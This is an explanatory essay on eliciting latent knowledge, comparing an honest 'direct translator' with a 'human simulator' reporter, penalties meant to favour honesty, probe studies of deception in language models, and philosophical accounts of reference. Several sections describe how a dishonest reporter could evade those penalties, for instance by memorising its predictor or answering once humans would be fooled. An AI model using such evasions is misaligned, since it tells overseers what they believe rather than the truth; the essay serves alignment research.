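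The result also depends on what the agent must do well. *General agents contain world models* (2025) shows that an agent can make optimal decisions without learning how its actions change the world, if its goal depends only on the immediate outcome. Similarly, a predictor scored only on footage does not have to adapt to changes that never affect the footage. To make the predictor track the diamond, researchers would have to move the diamond in ways the camera does not show and reward the predictor for locating it correctly. They could do this only when they already knew where the diamond was.

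## Does a faithful translator stay simple as the model grows?

If the direct translator and the human simulator give the same answers in every labelled case, something other than the labels must decide which one training produces. Researchers could add a regulariser, which is a penalty on some feature of the reporter besides its answers. Training would then minimise

loss = errors on labelled questions + λ × penalty,

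where λ sets how much the penalty counts. If the labels contain no mistakes, the first term is the same for both reporters, so training favours the one with the smaller penalty. An obvious thing to penalise is complexity, meaning roughly how many bits it takes to write the reporter down.

At first sight, a preference for simple reporters favours honesty. The human simulator needs a whole model of how people think robbers, cameras and diamonds affect one another. The direct translator only needs to find each of these things in the predictor, which already represents how they interact. Christiano and colleagues suggest increasing this advantage by training a reporter to answer a single question, such as whether a diamond is at a given place. A translator for that question needs only a few concepts, but a simulator still needs most of the human model. If one narrow reporter proved trustworthy,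 researchers could train a general reporter to agree with it.

The translator can grow with the predictor while the human simulator stays the same size, so past some point a complexity penalty could favour the simulator even for a single question.

### Two reporters in the Game of Life

The ELK report makes this precise with a Game of Life example in which people see only the number of live cells in each 1,000-by-1,000 block. Their world model is a short table of objects, including A, which has four cells and stays still, B, which has three and moves back and forth, and the five-cell D. They call anything they can't classify "active" or "stable". Colliding objects become active, and an active region emits a D on about 2% of steps.

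The predictor works with individual cells. It considers possible histories of the whole grid, discards those that conflict with the counts so far, and assigns probabilities to the rest. People ask how likely it is that a certain object is at a certain place and time. In simplified form, the two reporters are:

```
direct_translator(object, place, time):
    pattern = cells_that_make_up(object)
    answer = 0
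    for each possible history of the cells:
        if pattern is at place at time:
            answer += P(history)
    return answer

human_simulator(object, place, time):
    answer = 0
    for each possible history of the cells:
        counts = block_counts(history)
        for each story about objects that fits counts:
            if object is at place at time:
                answer += P(history) × P(story given counts)
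    return answer
```

The translator checks each history for D's five cells. The simulator reduces the history to counts and works out what a person would infer from them. If a large machine built from cells makes the counts change exactly as a passing D would, the translator answers that there is no D, while the simulator answers that there is one.

Most of the translator's length is in `cells_that_make_up`, which stores the pattern for each object, while most of the simulator's length is in the table of objects and their behaviour. Christiano and colleagues assume that as objects get larger, the stored patterns grow in proportion to the number of cells and the table grows more slowly. They give no figures, so the numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that for an object of *n* cells, translation takes *n* bits, one for each cell, and simulation takes 10,000 + 10√*n* bits.

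| Cells in the object | Translator (bits) | Simulator (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 10,022 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10,316 |
| 11,051 | 11,051 | 11,051 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 20,000 |

The translator is far shorter for small objects, but above about 11,000 cells a complexity penalty would select the simulator.

The crossing point could come much earlier, because a predictor that forecasts footage of people already needs a model of how people behave, and the simulator might reuse it. If reuse cut the simulator's 10,000 bits to 500, the simulator would become simpler than the translator at about 780 cells.

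It could also come much later, or never. A pattern with no regularity takes one bit per cell to describe, but many large patterns have much shorter descriptions. If a million-cell object always grows from the same 20 cells, the translator can store those 20 cells and the number of steps. Everyday concepts also cover many arrangements of matter. No translator could list every arrangement that counts as a diamond, so it would need a rule for recognising them. The rule's length depends on how regular diamonds are and need not increase with the number of atoms in one.

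Christiano and colleagues also concede that physics can't make translations grow longer without limit, because the physical world has finite complexity. They think other kinds of mismatch might, and point out that translation could already be complicated in existing networks. Their example shows that a complexity penalty can fail, which is enough to rule it out as a worst-case method. It doesn't show that the penalty would usually fail, and it is little help in predicting what would happen in any particular network.

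### Charging for computation

A short rule can take a long time to run, so researchers could penalise computation as well. The human simulator has to reason through the human model to answer even one question, whereas the translator might look up the answer. But if the predictor has 10¹³ nodes, the translator may have to read a great many of them to answer a question. The same problem arises in the Game of Life, where checking for a pattern takes time proportional to the number of cells. Christiano and colleagues assume that people observe larger objects more coarsely, so the simulator's work grows more slowly.

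The translator has one lasting advantage over the simulator. Inferring causes from observations can be extremely hard, and the translator can reuse the inferences the predictor has already made, while the simulator has to start again from the predicted footage. A larger predictor provides more inferences to reuse.

This helps only if some training cases are hard enough. If people could draw all the necessary conclusions with little computation, the simulator's computation would again stay fixed while the translator's grew. Extremely hard cases don't help either, since both reporters may fail at a problem such as breaking a code. Researchers would need cases that are hard to infer from footage, easy for someone who knows what the predictor has computed, and free of shortcuts that take less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out such a dataset and found this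 approach more hopeful than the earlier ones. They would even accept a reporter that used direct translation as only one step in a larger strategy, because researchers might then be able to extract that step.

Checking for consistency across many cases is one way to make the human simulator's task harder. Suppose repeatedly accessing one location in memory gives the SmartVault a 49% chance of corrupting the camera and a 1% chance of actually saving the diamond, but people think the chance of each is 1%. The predictor forecasts reassuring footage about half the time. Given such footage, a person would consider tampering and a successful defence equally likely, so the human simulator reports about 25% for each and almost never both. The direct translator reports 49% and 1%, as independent events. Researchers could penalise the simulator because it is suspicious for one event to nearly always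 exclude the other.

To hide this pattern, a dishonest reporter would have to identify where people's forecasts are wrong. Running the whole predictor many times would take a lot of computation. But a model only twice the size of the human's might reveal the same mistakes, and if the predictor were a trillion times larger than the human's model, running this intermediate model would take almost no computation by comparison. The dishonest reporter could then still require less computation than translation.

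### Answering before the footage is ready

Another penalty relies on the order of the predictor's computation, which produces the predicted footage last, after the variables that explain it. The human simulator needs the footage, but the translator can read the earlier variables. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose penalizing the reporter for all the computation needed to produce whatever it reads, plus its own computation. Including the reporter's own computation stops it from reading the predictor's raw inputs and redoing the rest of the work without penalty.

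Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts up a fake screen, which tears some time later. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, but the simulator has to wait until the predictor has also computed whether the tear will appear in the footage, because a person would learn of the theft only by seeing the tear.

The penalty fails when the predictor determines what people will believe before it determines what will happen. For example, a more careful thief might first rig the camera to show the diamond permanently, then take the diamond only if nobody can find out. Once the thief has rigged the camera, the predictor may not yet have determined whether the theft will happen, but it has already determined that people wouldn't notice a theft.

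The honest reporter answers "safe" only after finding a good argument that the diamond will stay in the vault. A dishonest reporter could stop there too, or after finding a good argument that people will *believe* the diamond stays there. Apart from the time spent looking for the second argument, this extra option can only let it finish sooner. If it saves time on even a few training cases, the time penalty may select the dishonest reporter, which will then miss the careful thief.

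### Reporters that fit only one predictor

A translator is specific to one predictor. It might detect a diamond by checking whether node 38 equals node 187, and its answers would be nonsense if those nodes meant something else. The human simulator depends only on where the predictor stores its videos, so it would work with many different predictors. Christiano and colleagues propose penalizing a reporter by the logarithm of the number of predictors it works with, in addition to a penalty for complexity or time.

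The logarithm makes this a measure of information. If people's model of the world is already known, describing how the predictor's nodes relate to it also reveals a lot about the predictor. The translator's parameters could then both define the reporter and help describe the predictor. A long translator might shorten the rest of the predictor's description enough to offset its own length. Researchers would estimate the number of compatible predictors by training an alternative predictor to be as simple as possible while still producing plausible answers with the same reporter.

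A dishonest reporter can get around this by memorising what its predictor looks like. Before answering, it checks a few randomly chosen nodes. It simulates a person if they match and gives a nonsensical answer if they don't. The reporter therefore works with only one predictor, and the checks take very little time.

This trick requires space to memorise the predictor, which can be small even when the predictor has a huge number of nodes. In the Game of Life, every cell follows the same rules. The Alignment Research Center's *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?* puts the length of those rules at perhaps 200 bits. Knowing the translator can therefore save at most about 200 bits on describing the rules, which would not offset a translator thousands of bits longer than the simulator.

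A real predictor of the physical world would also need a long description of how it starts out, including facts about people. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would make the penalty work, because the simulator describes people just as well as the translator does, but they did not consider the question settled. They were more optimistic when the predictor is much more complex than the reporter, which they thought was the usual case.

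### Searching for gliders

In 2022, ARC returned to the Game of Life with a different way of finding objects. In its example, scientists have two sensors, A and B, placed 25 cells apart along a diagonal. Each sensor fires when its cell is alive, which happens on 0.1% of steps. If the sensors were unrelated, B would fire exactly 100 steps after A on 0.0001% of steps, but this happens on 0.01%. The scientists suspect that something travels from A to B and call it a glider, although they don't know that it is the five-cell pattern called D above.

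Suppose scientists train a model to predict the readings of two sensors, A and B. The model fills a large grid at random, with 10% of the cells alive, and runs the rules of the Game of Life for 1,000 steps. ARC wanted to find the glider in this model by explaining why A and B so often fire in sequence. The explanation would estimate how often the five cells of a glider appear, pass A and reach B without hitting anything. In a new case, the scientists could check whether those events had occurred or the two sensors had fired for separate reasons. However, the explanation includes how gliders usually form, so this method may miss a glider that forms in an unusual way.

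For this to be practical, the scientists must be able to find the explanation. ARC first considered whether explanations might always be shorter than the models they explain, so that training could find both together. The Game of Life is a counterexample, because only the behaviour of a particular arrangement of 250 cells might explain a pattern in the data, and describing that arrangement could take more bits than describing the rules.

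But finding the glider still takes little compute. Gliders affect the readings noticeably only because the model simulates enough random cells for them to appear often, so a search that examines as many random cells should find them too. The search doesn't have to store the pattern in advance, so the number of bits in the pattern no longer determines how much compute is needed to find it.

This argument works best for small objects. If each cell in a grid has a 10% chance of starting alive, the chance that 250 particular cells all start alive is one in 10²⁵⁰. An arrangement that large could be common only if some simpler process built it or the model's starting conditions contained it. In the second case, the model already stores a description of it, though perhaps in a form that is hard to find. So the worst case would need an object that matters to people, occurs often enough to affect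 the data, and is still hard to find in the computation that produces it. ARC had found no clear example of this, but also had no proof that finding an explanation always takes less computation than finding and running the model.

It also identified a more basic assumption, that some efficient test can distinguish a safe diamond from a tampered camera when both produce the same footage. Without such a test, even perfect labels for every situation would not produce a good reporter. ARC describes this as a deeper problem than ELK, because in an important sense the predictor would not know about the tampering.

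The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has since narrowed its ambitions. *A bird's eye view of ARC's research* says that finding good explanations for everything a model does is probably too hard, and proposes concentrating on behaviour that could be catastrophic. In the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, one defence of searching for explanations compares the search to training. A network has too few parameters to memorise separately that apples fall, that pears fall and so on, yet training still finds a general theory, and a search for explanations might make similar trade-offs.

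The Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes an algorithm that estimates the average output of a multilayer perceptron, a simple kind of neural network, from its weights. It needs less computation than running the network on random inputs. But it is guaranteed to be accurate only on average over possible settings of the weights, whereas a translator has to work for the particular weights that training produces.

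### Probes on larger models

Probes give a rough measure of how hard it is to translate today's models into human concepts. A probe's accuracy alone can mislead, since a complex probe may compute part of the answer itself. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), Elena Voita and Ivan Titov therefore proposed in 2020 that a probe be scored by its description length, which reflects both its accuracy and its complexity.

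So far, simple probes have generally become more accurate as models have grown. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) tested whether linear probes could tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones in 25 models, using 67 sets of sentences. Probes succeeded on nine sets for Pythia-14m, which has 14 million parameters, and on 63 for Qwen3-14B, which is about a thousand times as large. Model size was the best predictor of success. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (2026) cites an earlier finding that linear probes also read places and times more accurately from larger versions of Llama-2. In its own formula, a probe's error depends on the number of labels multiplied by the square root of the model's size, so a model four times as large needs half as many labels for the same error.

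*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (Kumar, 2026) tested linear probes on four Gemma 3 models, ranging from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, that were prompted to deceive in some of their answers. The probes had an AUROC of at least 0.998 on every model, where AUROC is the probability that a probe scores a randomly chosen deceptive example higher than a randomly chosen honest one. Ten directions in the activations were enough for an AUROC of at least 0.977, with no sign that larger models needed more. A full linear probe has one weight for each number in the activation, so it grew from 1,152 weights to 5,376, less than fivefold, while the model grew 27-fold.

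The larger models were also harder to probe in other ways. When their answers imitated pirates, poets or other styles, probes trained without such examples fell to chance on the 27-billion-parameter model. Training on four of the styles restored the average score to 0.983 on four others, so the information was present but finding it required more varied training examples. Probes also transferred less well between some kinds of deception. A probe trained on role-play and tested on answers that contradicted the model's own beliefs scored 0.854 at 4 billion parameters but 0.222 at 27 billion. A translator for deception in general might therefore need several parts, even if each part is simple.

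It is also unclear what these probes detect. In 29–41% of the supposedly deceptive examples in the main dataset, the model gave the correct answer despite its instructions, and the probes scored these about as highly as successful lies. Kumar notes that they may be detecting an intention to deceive or merely the kind of prompt.

These results count against the idea that translation always gets more complex as models grow. But grammar, places and lying are concepts that language models can learn from human writing, and researchers already had labels for them. A predictor trained on camera footage would have less reason to organise its variables around human concepts. Larger language models may also represent what people *believe* more clearly, which would make the human simulator simpler too. To learn which reporter a penalty would favour, researchers would have to measure the complexity of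 the translator and the simulator in the same models, using cases where the truth and people's beliefs differ.

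## What makes something in the model the thing a human word refers to?

A penalty on complexity or computation can lead training to prefer one reporter to another, but neither the penalty nor the labels explain what would make the preferred one correct. Suppose a predictor has 40 possible states and people can label 30 of them "diamond in the vault" or "no diamond in the vault". A function may answer either way on the other 10, so 2¹⁰ = 1,024 functions agree with every label. One of them tracks where the diamond is, another tracks what a person would believe about it, and most of the rest match nothing people have a word for.

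Something beyond the labels must determine which of these functions "diamond" refers to. Researchers first studied this problem in machines that pursue goals, because a goal about diamonds needs the same connection to the world as a question about diamonds.

### Carrying a goal into a new model

In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), Peter de Blanc considers an agent whose goal assigns a numerical utility to every state in its model of the world. The agent then learns that the model is wrong and adopts another. For example, if its goal was to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the motion of atoms, that goal no longer has a clear meaning once the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects.

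His solution is a map φ that turns each state of the new model into a probability distribution over states of the old one. The utility of a new state *s* is then the average utility of the old states it might correspond to:

U_new(*s*) = Σ φ(*o* | *s*) U_old(*o*), summed over the old states *o*.

To choose φ, he pairs it with a second map from the old model to the new one, and requires that each model be able to simulate the other. For instance, one can predict the effect of an action by translating a new state into the old model, applying the old model's rules and translating the result back. This prediction should be close to the new model's direct prediction. The two models should also predict similar sensor readings through the maps. A program adjusts both maps to make the total mismatch as small as it can.

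De Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can move left or right, and it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five locations. The best map from ten runs of the program was:

| Location in the new model | Location in the old model |
|---|---|
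| 1 (left end) | 1 |
| 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, with a probability of about one half each |
| 4 | 3 |
| 5 (right end) | 4 (right end) |

The new right end gets a utility of 1 and every other location gets 0, which seems right. Other goals would not transfer as well. If the agent's goal had been to stand in the second location from the left, the same map would give the new middle location a utility of 0.503.

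The method also can't separate states that play the same role. Suppose a sealed box contains a coin, and no action or sensor reading ever depends on whether it shows heads or tails. Swapping heads and tails in the map changes none of the predictions, so an agent that wanted heads might end up wanting tails.

De Blanc called the method ad hoc. It works only for models with a finite number of states and is impractical to compute for large ones. ARC believes that counterexamples like those against complexity and time penalties also defeat it. For example, a map could take each of the predictor's states to the story a person would infer from the footage. This map would match the camera readings very well, and the stories would mostly unfold as people expect.

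### Diamonds made of basic carbon

Eliezer Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer shows how a goal can lose its connection to the world. *Ontology identification problem*, an article in the online encyclopedia Arbital, describes a machine with unlimited computing power and the seemingly exact goal of maximising the number of carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms.

In one version, the programmers know about atoms but not about nuclei. They restrict the machine to hypotheses in which the universe consists of classical atoms. These hypotheses represent each carbon atom by the number 6 and a list of the atoms it is bound to. To measure diamond, the machine counts the 6s bound to exactly four other 6s.

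The machine then sees the results of experiments in nuclear and quantum physics. It can't conclude that atoms have parts, because none of its hypotheses allows this. The simplest hypothesis that still fits is a universe of classical atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls what the machine's webcam shows. The machine now tries to increase the amount of diamond in the universe outside the simulation. Its actions are hard to predict, but its goal would be unrelated to the diamonds its programmers had in mind.

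When chemists learned about protons, they concluded that a carbon atom has a nucleus with six protons and went on using the word "diamond". The Arbital article calls this step "utility rebinding" and says that nobody had proposed a candidate formula for it. If the machine had also learned to recognise programmers as objects made of basic carbon atoms, it couldn't simply ask them what to do. The problem might also arise without new physics, since the machine could find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered anything about nuclei.

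A commenter on the article objects that the example is misleading because it tempts people to define diamonds by hand. The commenter argues that a system that had learned the word "programmer" from experience could use the same learning process to find programmers after its model of physics changed. This is a good reason not to write definitions in terms of basic atoms. But the argument assumes that the learning process attached the word to the right thing, and the 1,024 functions show that correct labels don't guarantee this.

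*The Pointers Problem* describes the same difficulty in people's own models. People ask and care about variables in their models of the world. Those models may be mistaken, and people want to know the variables' true values, not their own estimates. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks them to rank the worlds. If the person ranks a world lower only when the pictures show mass graves, the AI may learn that the person prefers killings that stay out of the news. The person's choices depend on their estimates, so choices alone can't show that they care about the killings themselves.

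An AI could use the person's model, but then its predictions may be wrong. If it uses its own model instead, the variables the person cares about may not be defined in it. Wentworth thinks some human concepts do have referents that other minds could find. Trees, for example, form a repeating pattern, so an observer can learn about others by examining one. He later developed this idea into the theory of natural latents, and *What does the natural abstraction framework say about ELK* describes ELK as one of the main intended uses of that framework.

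Philosophers have proposed several other accounts of what connects a word to its referent. Each suggests something a trainer could measure in the SmartVault.

### Whatever fits the description

Frank Ramsey and David Lewis developed a way to define a theory's terms using the theory itself. To define "diamond" this way, we write everything people believe about diamonds as one long statement, T(diamond), and replace the word with a variable, *x*. Diamonds are then whatever *x* makes T(*x*) true. We can define several unfamiliar terms together by giving each its own variable. Lewis allowed for some false beliefs by accepting an *x* that makes nearly all of the statement true, as long as nothing else does about as well.

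A trainer could apply this to a candidate function *f* by measuring how many beliefs about diamonds come out true, according to the predictor, when "diamond" means *f*:

score(*f*) = Σ *w*ᵢ × P(belief *i* is true when "diamond" means *f*),

where *w*ᵢ is how much belief *i* matters.

ARC's proposal for finding diamonds in a predictor that reasons about quarks closely resembles this. The trained part of the reporter would contain only a short description of diamonds as rare, hard, sparkly and found in the earth's mantle, and a search would work out the rest of the translation. The description might take fewer bits than the human simulator, which could make the translator viable when writing out the full translation would make it too long.

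A description of diamonds as rare, hard, sparkly and found in the mantle also fits some moissanite, a natural form of silicon carbide. Adding more facts, such as that diamonds consist of carbon, would exclude moissanite but not the human simulator. ARC considers this the proposal's main difficulty, because the description has to specify a family of functions that excludes the simulator. Machine learning could be used to search for such a family, but ARC did not know whether one exists.

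Descriptions also fail when people's beliefs are badly wrong. People who thought whales were fish were still talking about whales, although no fish matched much of what they said. This is one reason Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam argued in the 1970s that reference often depends on contact with things instead of descriptions of them.

### Whatever caused the samples

Kripke and Putnam argue that people attach a word such as "gold" to samples and pass the word on to one another, and that it refers to whatever is of the same kind as the samples, even if nobody knows what that kind is. In Putnam's example, a distant planet is just like Earth except that its rivers contain a different substance, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. People there also say "water", but they mean XYZ, because that is what they have been drinking and pointing at.

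The diamond maximizer's designers could use this idea by defining diamonds as the causes of labelled pictures of diamonds, as the Arbital article suggests. They would need a model in which causes are easy to identify. In the SmartVault, a trainer could alter the predictor's variables one at a time and record which changes affect the forecast images that people label "diamond".

When a person labels camera images by whether a diamond is present, each label has many causes. Light from a lamp reflects off the diamond into the camera, the person looks at the image and forms a belief, and the belief produces the label. The trainer can rule out the lamp by including images taken in other lighting. The person's belief is harder to rule out because it comes between the diamond and the label every time. When a thief fools the camera, the label matches what the person believes rather than whether the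 diamond is there, so a search for the most reliable cause of the labels will find the belief.

The Arbital article mentions a stranger failure, which it attributes to Paul Christiano. If an AI thinks that distant superintelligences may be simulating many copies of it, those superintelligences could change what it considers the most probable cause of its own data by choosing what the copies see. That would change what the AI takes "diamond" to mean.

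Causes can also help distinguish a diamond from a lookalike. ARC gives the example of someone who appears on camera today and looks just like the person who was there yesterday. The usual cause is that people change little in a day. If an attacker has kidnapped the person and sent a double, the resemblance has a different cause, and ARC wants a reporter to tell these cases apart even if it can't describe the attack. For the vault, a trainer would ask why the stone looks the same as it did yesterday. This requires a way to find "nobody moved it" among the predictor's variables, though not a definition of diamonds.

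### The most natural candidate

A causal account needs a way to decide what counts as the same kind. The stone in a sample is a diamond, but it is also a gem, a lump of carbon and a shiny object. Lewis answered that some properties mark real divisions in nature, while others group things arbitrarily. On his view, a word refers to the candidate that best combines matching people's use of the word with being natural in this sense.

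Lewis suggested judging how natural a property is by how short its definition would be in terms of fundamental physics. A trainer can measure length only in the predictor's own terms, so in practice this becomes the complexity penalty again. The penalty is good at removing arbitrary candidates. ARC gives the example of a reporter that answers correctly unless the year is 2022, when it says "banana", and sets such cases aside because ordinary regularisation should prevent them.

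But people are a regular part of the world, and a good predictor has reasons to model their beliefs. What a person would believe is therefore not an arbitrary property, and the human simulator may be a natural candidate too. In the Game of Life example, it is the shorter candidate once objects are large enough. Also, if the predictor's variables don't correspond to any natural division, the fact that a function is short when written in those variables is poor evidence that it is natural.

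Even a good measure of naturalness can mislead, because people often care about things that are not natural kinds. "Jade" covers two different minerals, and a strong preference for natural kinds would assign the word to only one of them. If the vault's owner cares about a particular diamond, "a diamond is in the vault" may be more natural than "*that* diamond is in the vault", but the first claim would stay true if a thief swapped the stone for another diamond.

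### Interpreting the whole speaker

Donald Davidson proposed in 1973 that nobody can work out what a speaker's words mean without also working out what the speaker believes. If someone points at moissanite and says "diamond", the word may mean moissanite or the speaker may have made a mistake. An interpreter has to assign meanings and beliefs together, choosing those that make the speaker most reasonable overall. Under Davidson's principle of charity, the interpreter treats most of the speaker's beliefs as true.

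In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the philosopher David Chalmers contrasts Davidson's version of radical interpretation with the one Lewis gave in 1974. Davidson's interpreter has only a person's behaviour to work from, while Lewis's knows every physical fact about a man called Karl, including what is happening inside his head, and has to work out what Karl believes, what he wants and what his words mean.

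A trainer using Davidson's approach would score translations of the owner's whole vocabulary at once, including "camera", "looks" and "believe". Applied crudely, charity gives the wrong answer. When a photograph covers the lens, the owner says "the diamond is in the vault" even if it is gone. This sentence can be made true by taking it to mean that it *looks* as if the diamond is in the vault, but then the human simulator is the correct translator.

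A better interpreter would aim to make the owner's beliefs reasonable given the available evidence, rather than true whatever happens. The owner's belief about the diamond is then a reasonable mistake. The way people react to discovering their mistakes supports this reading. An owner who sees the photograph fall off the lens says, "I thought the diamond was there, but it was gone," rather than claiming that it was in the vault until that moment.

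A related proposal, in the first comment on *The Pointers Problem*, is to have an AI learn how people think their concepts should change when they discover that something, such as a ghost, doesn't exist, rather than impose a general method for matching models. In the vault example, a trainer could collect the judgments people make after learning about a deception and prefer reporters that agree with those judgments. This rules out a reporter that describes only appearances, but not one that simulates a better-informed person.

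### What do the model's own states represent?

All these accounts concern the word, but researchers also need to know which of the predictor's internal states represent the thing it refers to. Chalmers groups theories of representation under two principles. Under the information principle, a state represents whatever it correlates with in the relevant conditions, such as during training. Under the use principle, a state represents whatever its effects on later processing and behaviour are directed at. Probes mostly measure information, while experiments that alter a state and observe the results measure use.

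If no training case fools anyone, a neuron that tracks the diamond and one that tracks people's beliefs about it carry the same information, so information alone can't tell them apart. A theory based only on what activates a neuron also makes it hard to say when the neuron is wrong. If a convincing fake activates it too, the neuron may represent "diamond or convincing fake", in which case it is never wrong. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem. Chalmers notes that Harding (2024) adds a third requirement, that a state must be able to misrepresent.

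A researcher can tell the two neurons apart by how the predictor uses them. If the researcher sets the neuron that tracks the diamond to "absent", the predicted reading of a scale under the pedestal should change. Setting the neuron that tracks beliefs to "absent" should instead change the prediction of whether the owner calls the police. This is a better test than a probe, but it works only if the researcher can think of a consequence that depends on the diamond and not on beliefs, and if the predictor represents that consequence.

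Intervention can also mislead. In work that Chalmers discusses, Meng and colleagues edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The model then advised people who wanted to see the tower to go to Rome, which suggests that the edit changed something like a belief. But it did not complete the prompt "Rome has a tower called" with "the Eiffel Tower". Chalmers concludes that the method doesn't appear to have found a robust representation of the fact.

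Finding a concept in a model also doesn't show what the model represents as true. Chalmers points out that the concepts *kill* and *humans* may be active whether a system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". The same proposition may also be a goal, a belief or a supposition. In the vault, "the diamond is on its pedestal" could be what the predictor has inferred or what it expects the owner to think. A reporter that finds the proposition without finding its role could confuse the two.

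Chalmers proposes a long-term goal of building "thought logging" systems, which would list a model's beliefs, goals and probabilities as it works. Probes fall well short of this because they test only for what researchers choose in advance. He allows that some of a model's propositions may be impossible to express in any human language, so a log might need new notation and still be imperfect.

If Putnam is right about water, the contents of the log would depend on more than the model's internals. Two identical predictors, one on Earth and one on the planet with XYZ, would represent different liquids. Chalmers suggests giving the interpreter facts about the model's surroundings, or using descriptions such as "the clear liquid around here" instead. The equivalent for the vault would be "the clear stone on this pedestal", which distinguishes the stone from its photograph but not from a well-made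 fake.

### Could rival interpretations all fit?

W. V. O. Quine argued in 1960 that no amount of evidence about behaviour would settle every question of translation. His example is a linguist who hears a speaker say "gavagai" whenever a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", since the two are always present together. The linguist could ask whether this gavagai is the same as that one, but that requires a translation of "same", which the linguist can adjust to fit either meaning.

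This kind of indeterminacy seems harmless for a vault owner. If a thief takes the stone, the owner learns of the theft whether the translation refers to diamonds or to undetached parts of diamonds. The choice between the direct translator and the human simulator does matter to the owner, because their answers differ.

Putnam later gave an argument from logic that seems to threaten any account of reference. Suppose the thief has the diamond in a pack and a photograph covers the lens. One can swap the diamond and the photograph throughout the interpretation:

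| Expression | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "the diamond" | the diamond | the photograph |
| "the photograph" | the photograph | the diamond |
| "is in the pack" | true of the diamond | true of the photograph |
| "covers the lens" | true of the photograph | true of the diamond |

Both interpretations make "the diamond is in the pack" true and "the diamond covers the lens" false. This kind of reinterpretation can preserve the truth or falsity of every sentence in any set, however large, if one reinterprets all the other expressions to match. So the truth of people's sentences can't determine what their words refer to.

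The swap leaves every answer unchanged, but Putnam used a related theorem to reach a stronger conclusion, that any consistent theory is true under some interpretation if the world contains enough objects. An owner deceived by the photograph has consistent beliefs. So if the predictor has enough variables, some way of matching the owner's words to them makes all those beliefs true, including the belief that the diamond is safe. A trainer who only rewards agreement with people's beliefs is searching for an interpretation of this kind.

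The obvious reply is that reference also requires the right causal connection. Putnam answered that a theory of causes is "just more theory", and that the word "causes" is as open to reinterpretation as the word "diamond". Lewis and others objected that reference depends on whether the causal connection exists, not on whether a sentence about it is true. This objection is persuasive for a trained network, because a researcher can change a neuron and watch the forecast change without having to ask the reporter whether one caused the other.

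Lewis himself replied that the world itself makes some interpretations better than others. No one means a predicate that applies to the photograph exactly when an ordinary predicate would apply to the diamond, because such a predicate is too contrived. This reply rules out the swapped interpretation but not the human simulator, which needs no contrived predicates.

Others accept some indeterminacy. Davidson compared rival interpretations to the Celsius and Fahrenheit scales, which use different numbers to record the same facts. For ELK, this comparison holds only if the interpretations agree about whether the diamond is gone.

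ARC sees a better philosophical account of correspondence as one possible approach to ELK, but is not sure it is necessary. Its researchers test proposals on cases where the right answer is already clear, so they can recognise a failure without a theory of reference. Building a reporter requires more than recognising failures. ARC argues that if researchers could fully state the checks they use to choose between interpretations of a network, they could use those checks as a training loss, and that without such a statement nobody knows whether the checks will still work on more powerful models.

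## What is the right answer when a human concept breaks down?

Some cases have no clear right answer, because a powerful system could create situations that nobody considered when learning to use the words. For example, someone might take the diamond apart and rebuild it. A reporter could then have access to every physical fact about the vault and still have no obviously correct answer to "Is the diamond there?"

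A concept can break down because its boundary is vague. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* describes a boy who looks borderline obese. His mother can try to settle the matter by calculating his body mass index, so he may be a borderline case only for people who judge by eye. No inquiry could settle an absolute borderline case, just as none could find the smallest number of grains that make a heap. When a case is borderline only for people watching the footage, the predictor may have the answer, and an honest reporter should give it, but an absolute borderline case has no answer to elicit.

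Kit Fine gives an example in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). Suppose the only rules for an invented word, "nice", are that a number is nice if it is greater than 15 and not nice if it is less than 13. Nobody can discover whether 14 is nice, because the rules don't cover it.

A concept can also belong to a false theory. Miasma was the bad air that people once blamed for epidemics, and phlogiston was the substance that chemists thought escaped from burning things. Defining these concepts more precisely would not help, because nothing behaves as the theories say.

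Other concepts seem clear until something unexpected happens. In a 1945 paper, the philosopher Friedrich Waismann imagined a cat that grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying. It might be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species, and people have never needed a rule for deciding. Waismann called this "open texture". According to Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, the original German term means "porosity of concepts".

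*Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* criticises Waismann for not properly separating what a word means from how people find out whether it applies. The difference matters for ELK because a reporter can supply missing evidence about whether a concept applies, but it can't supply a rule that the concept lacks. A system that searches through unfamiliar plans is likely to produce unfamiliar situations, and concepts that work well today may fail in them.

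### A chair, a fever and a strawberry

Christiano and colleagues use several borderline cases to explain what they want from a reporter. In one, an AI describes the world as constantly changing fields, and a person asks, "Is this the same chair I was sitting on a minute ago?" The answer should normally be yes, even though the AI may have no variable for a lasting object, because people use "the same chair" to explain why the chair at 7:06 looks just like the chair at 7:05.

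Now suppose someone secretly swapped the chair for a lookalike at 7:05. It would be wrong to answer that the chair looks the same because nothing has happened to it. That answer would also be wrong if someone had replaced the chair one tiny piece at a time during that minute. People could argue about whether it is still the same chair, but either way it looks the same because someone chose matching pieces.

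An AI may know about viruses while the people it answers believe that miasma causes flu. The AI does not have to teach them about germs. If ten people fall ill after a party, and miasma is their only explanation for such a pattern, the AI should say that miasma was present. If a bioterrorist poisoned everyone on the guest list, it should not say so. "Miasma" then refers to whatever usually causes the pattern, as in causal theories of reference. Christiano and colleagues hold this answer tentatively, and would not accept a case about miasma as a counterexample because the concept is too poor to support clear statements. The answer could also do harm, since people told that miasma was present may air the room and neglect to wash their hands.

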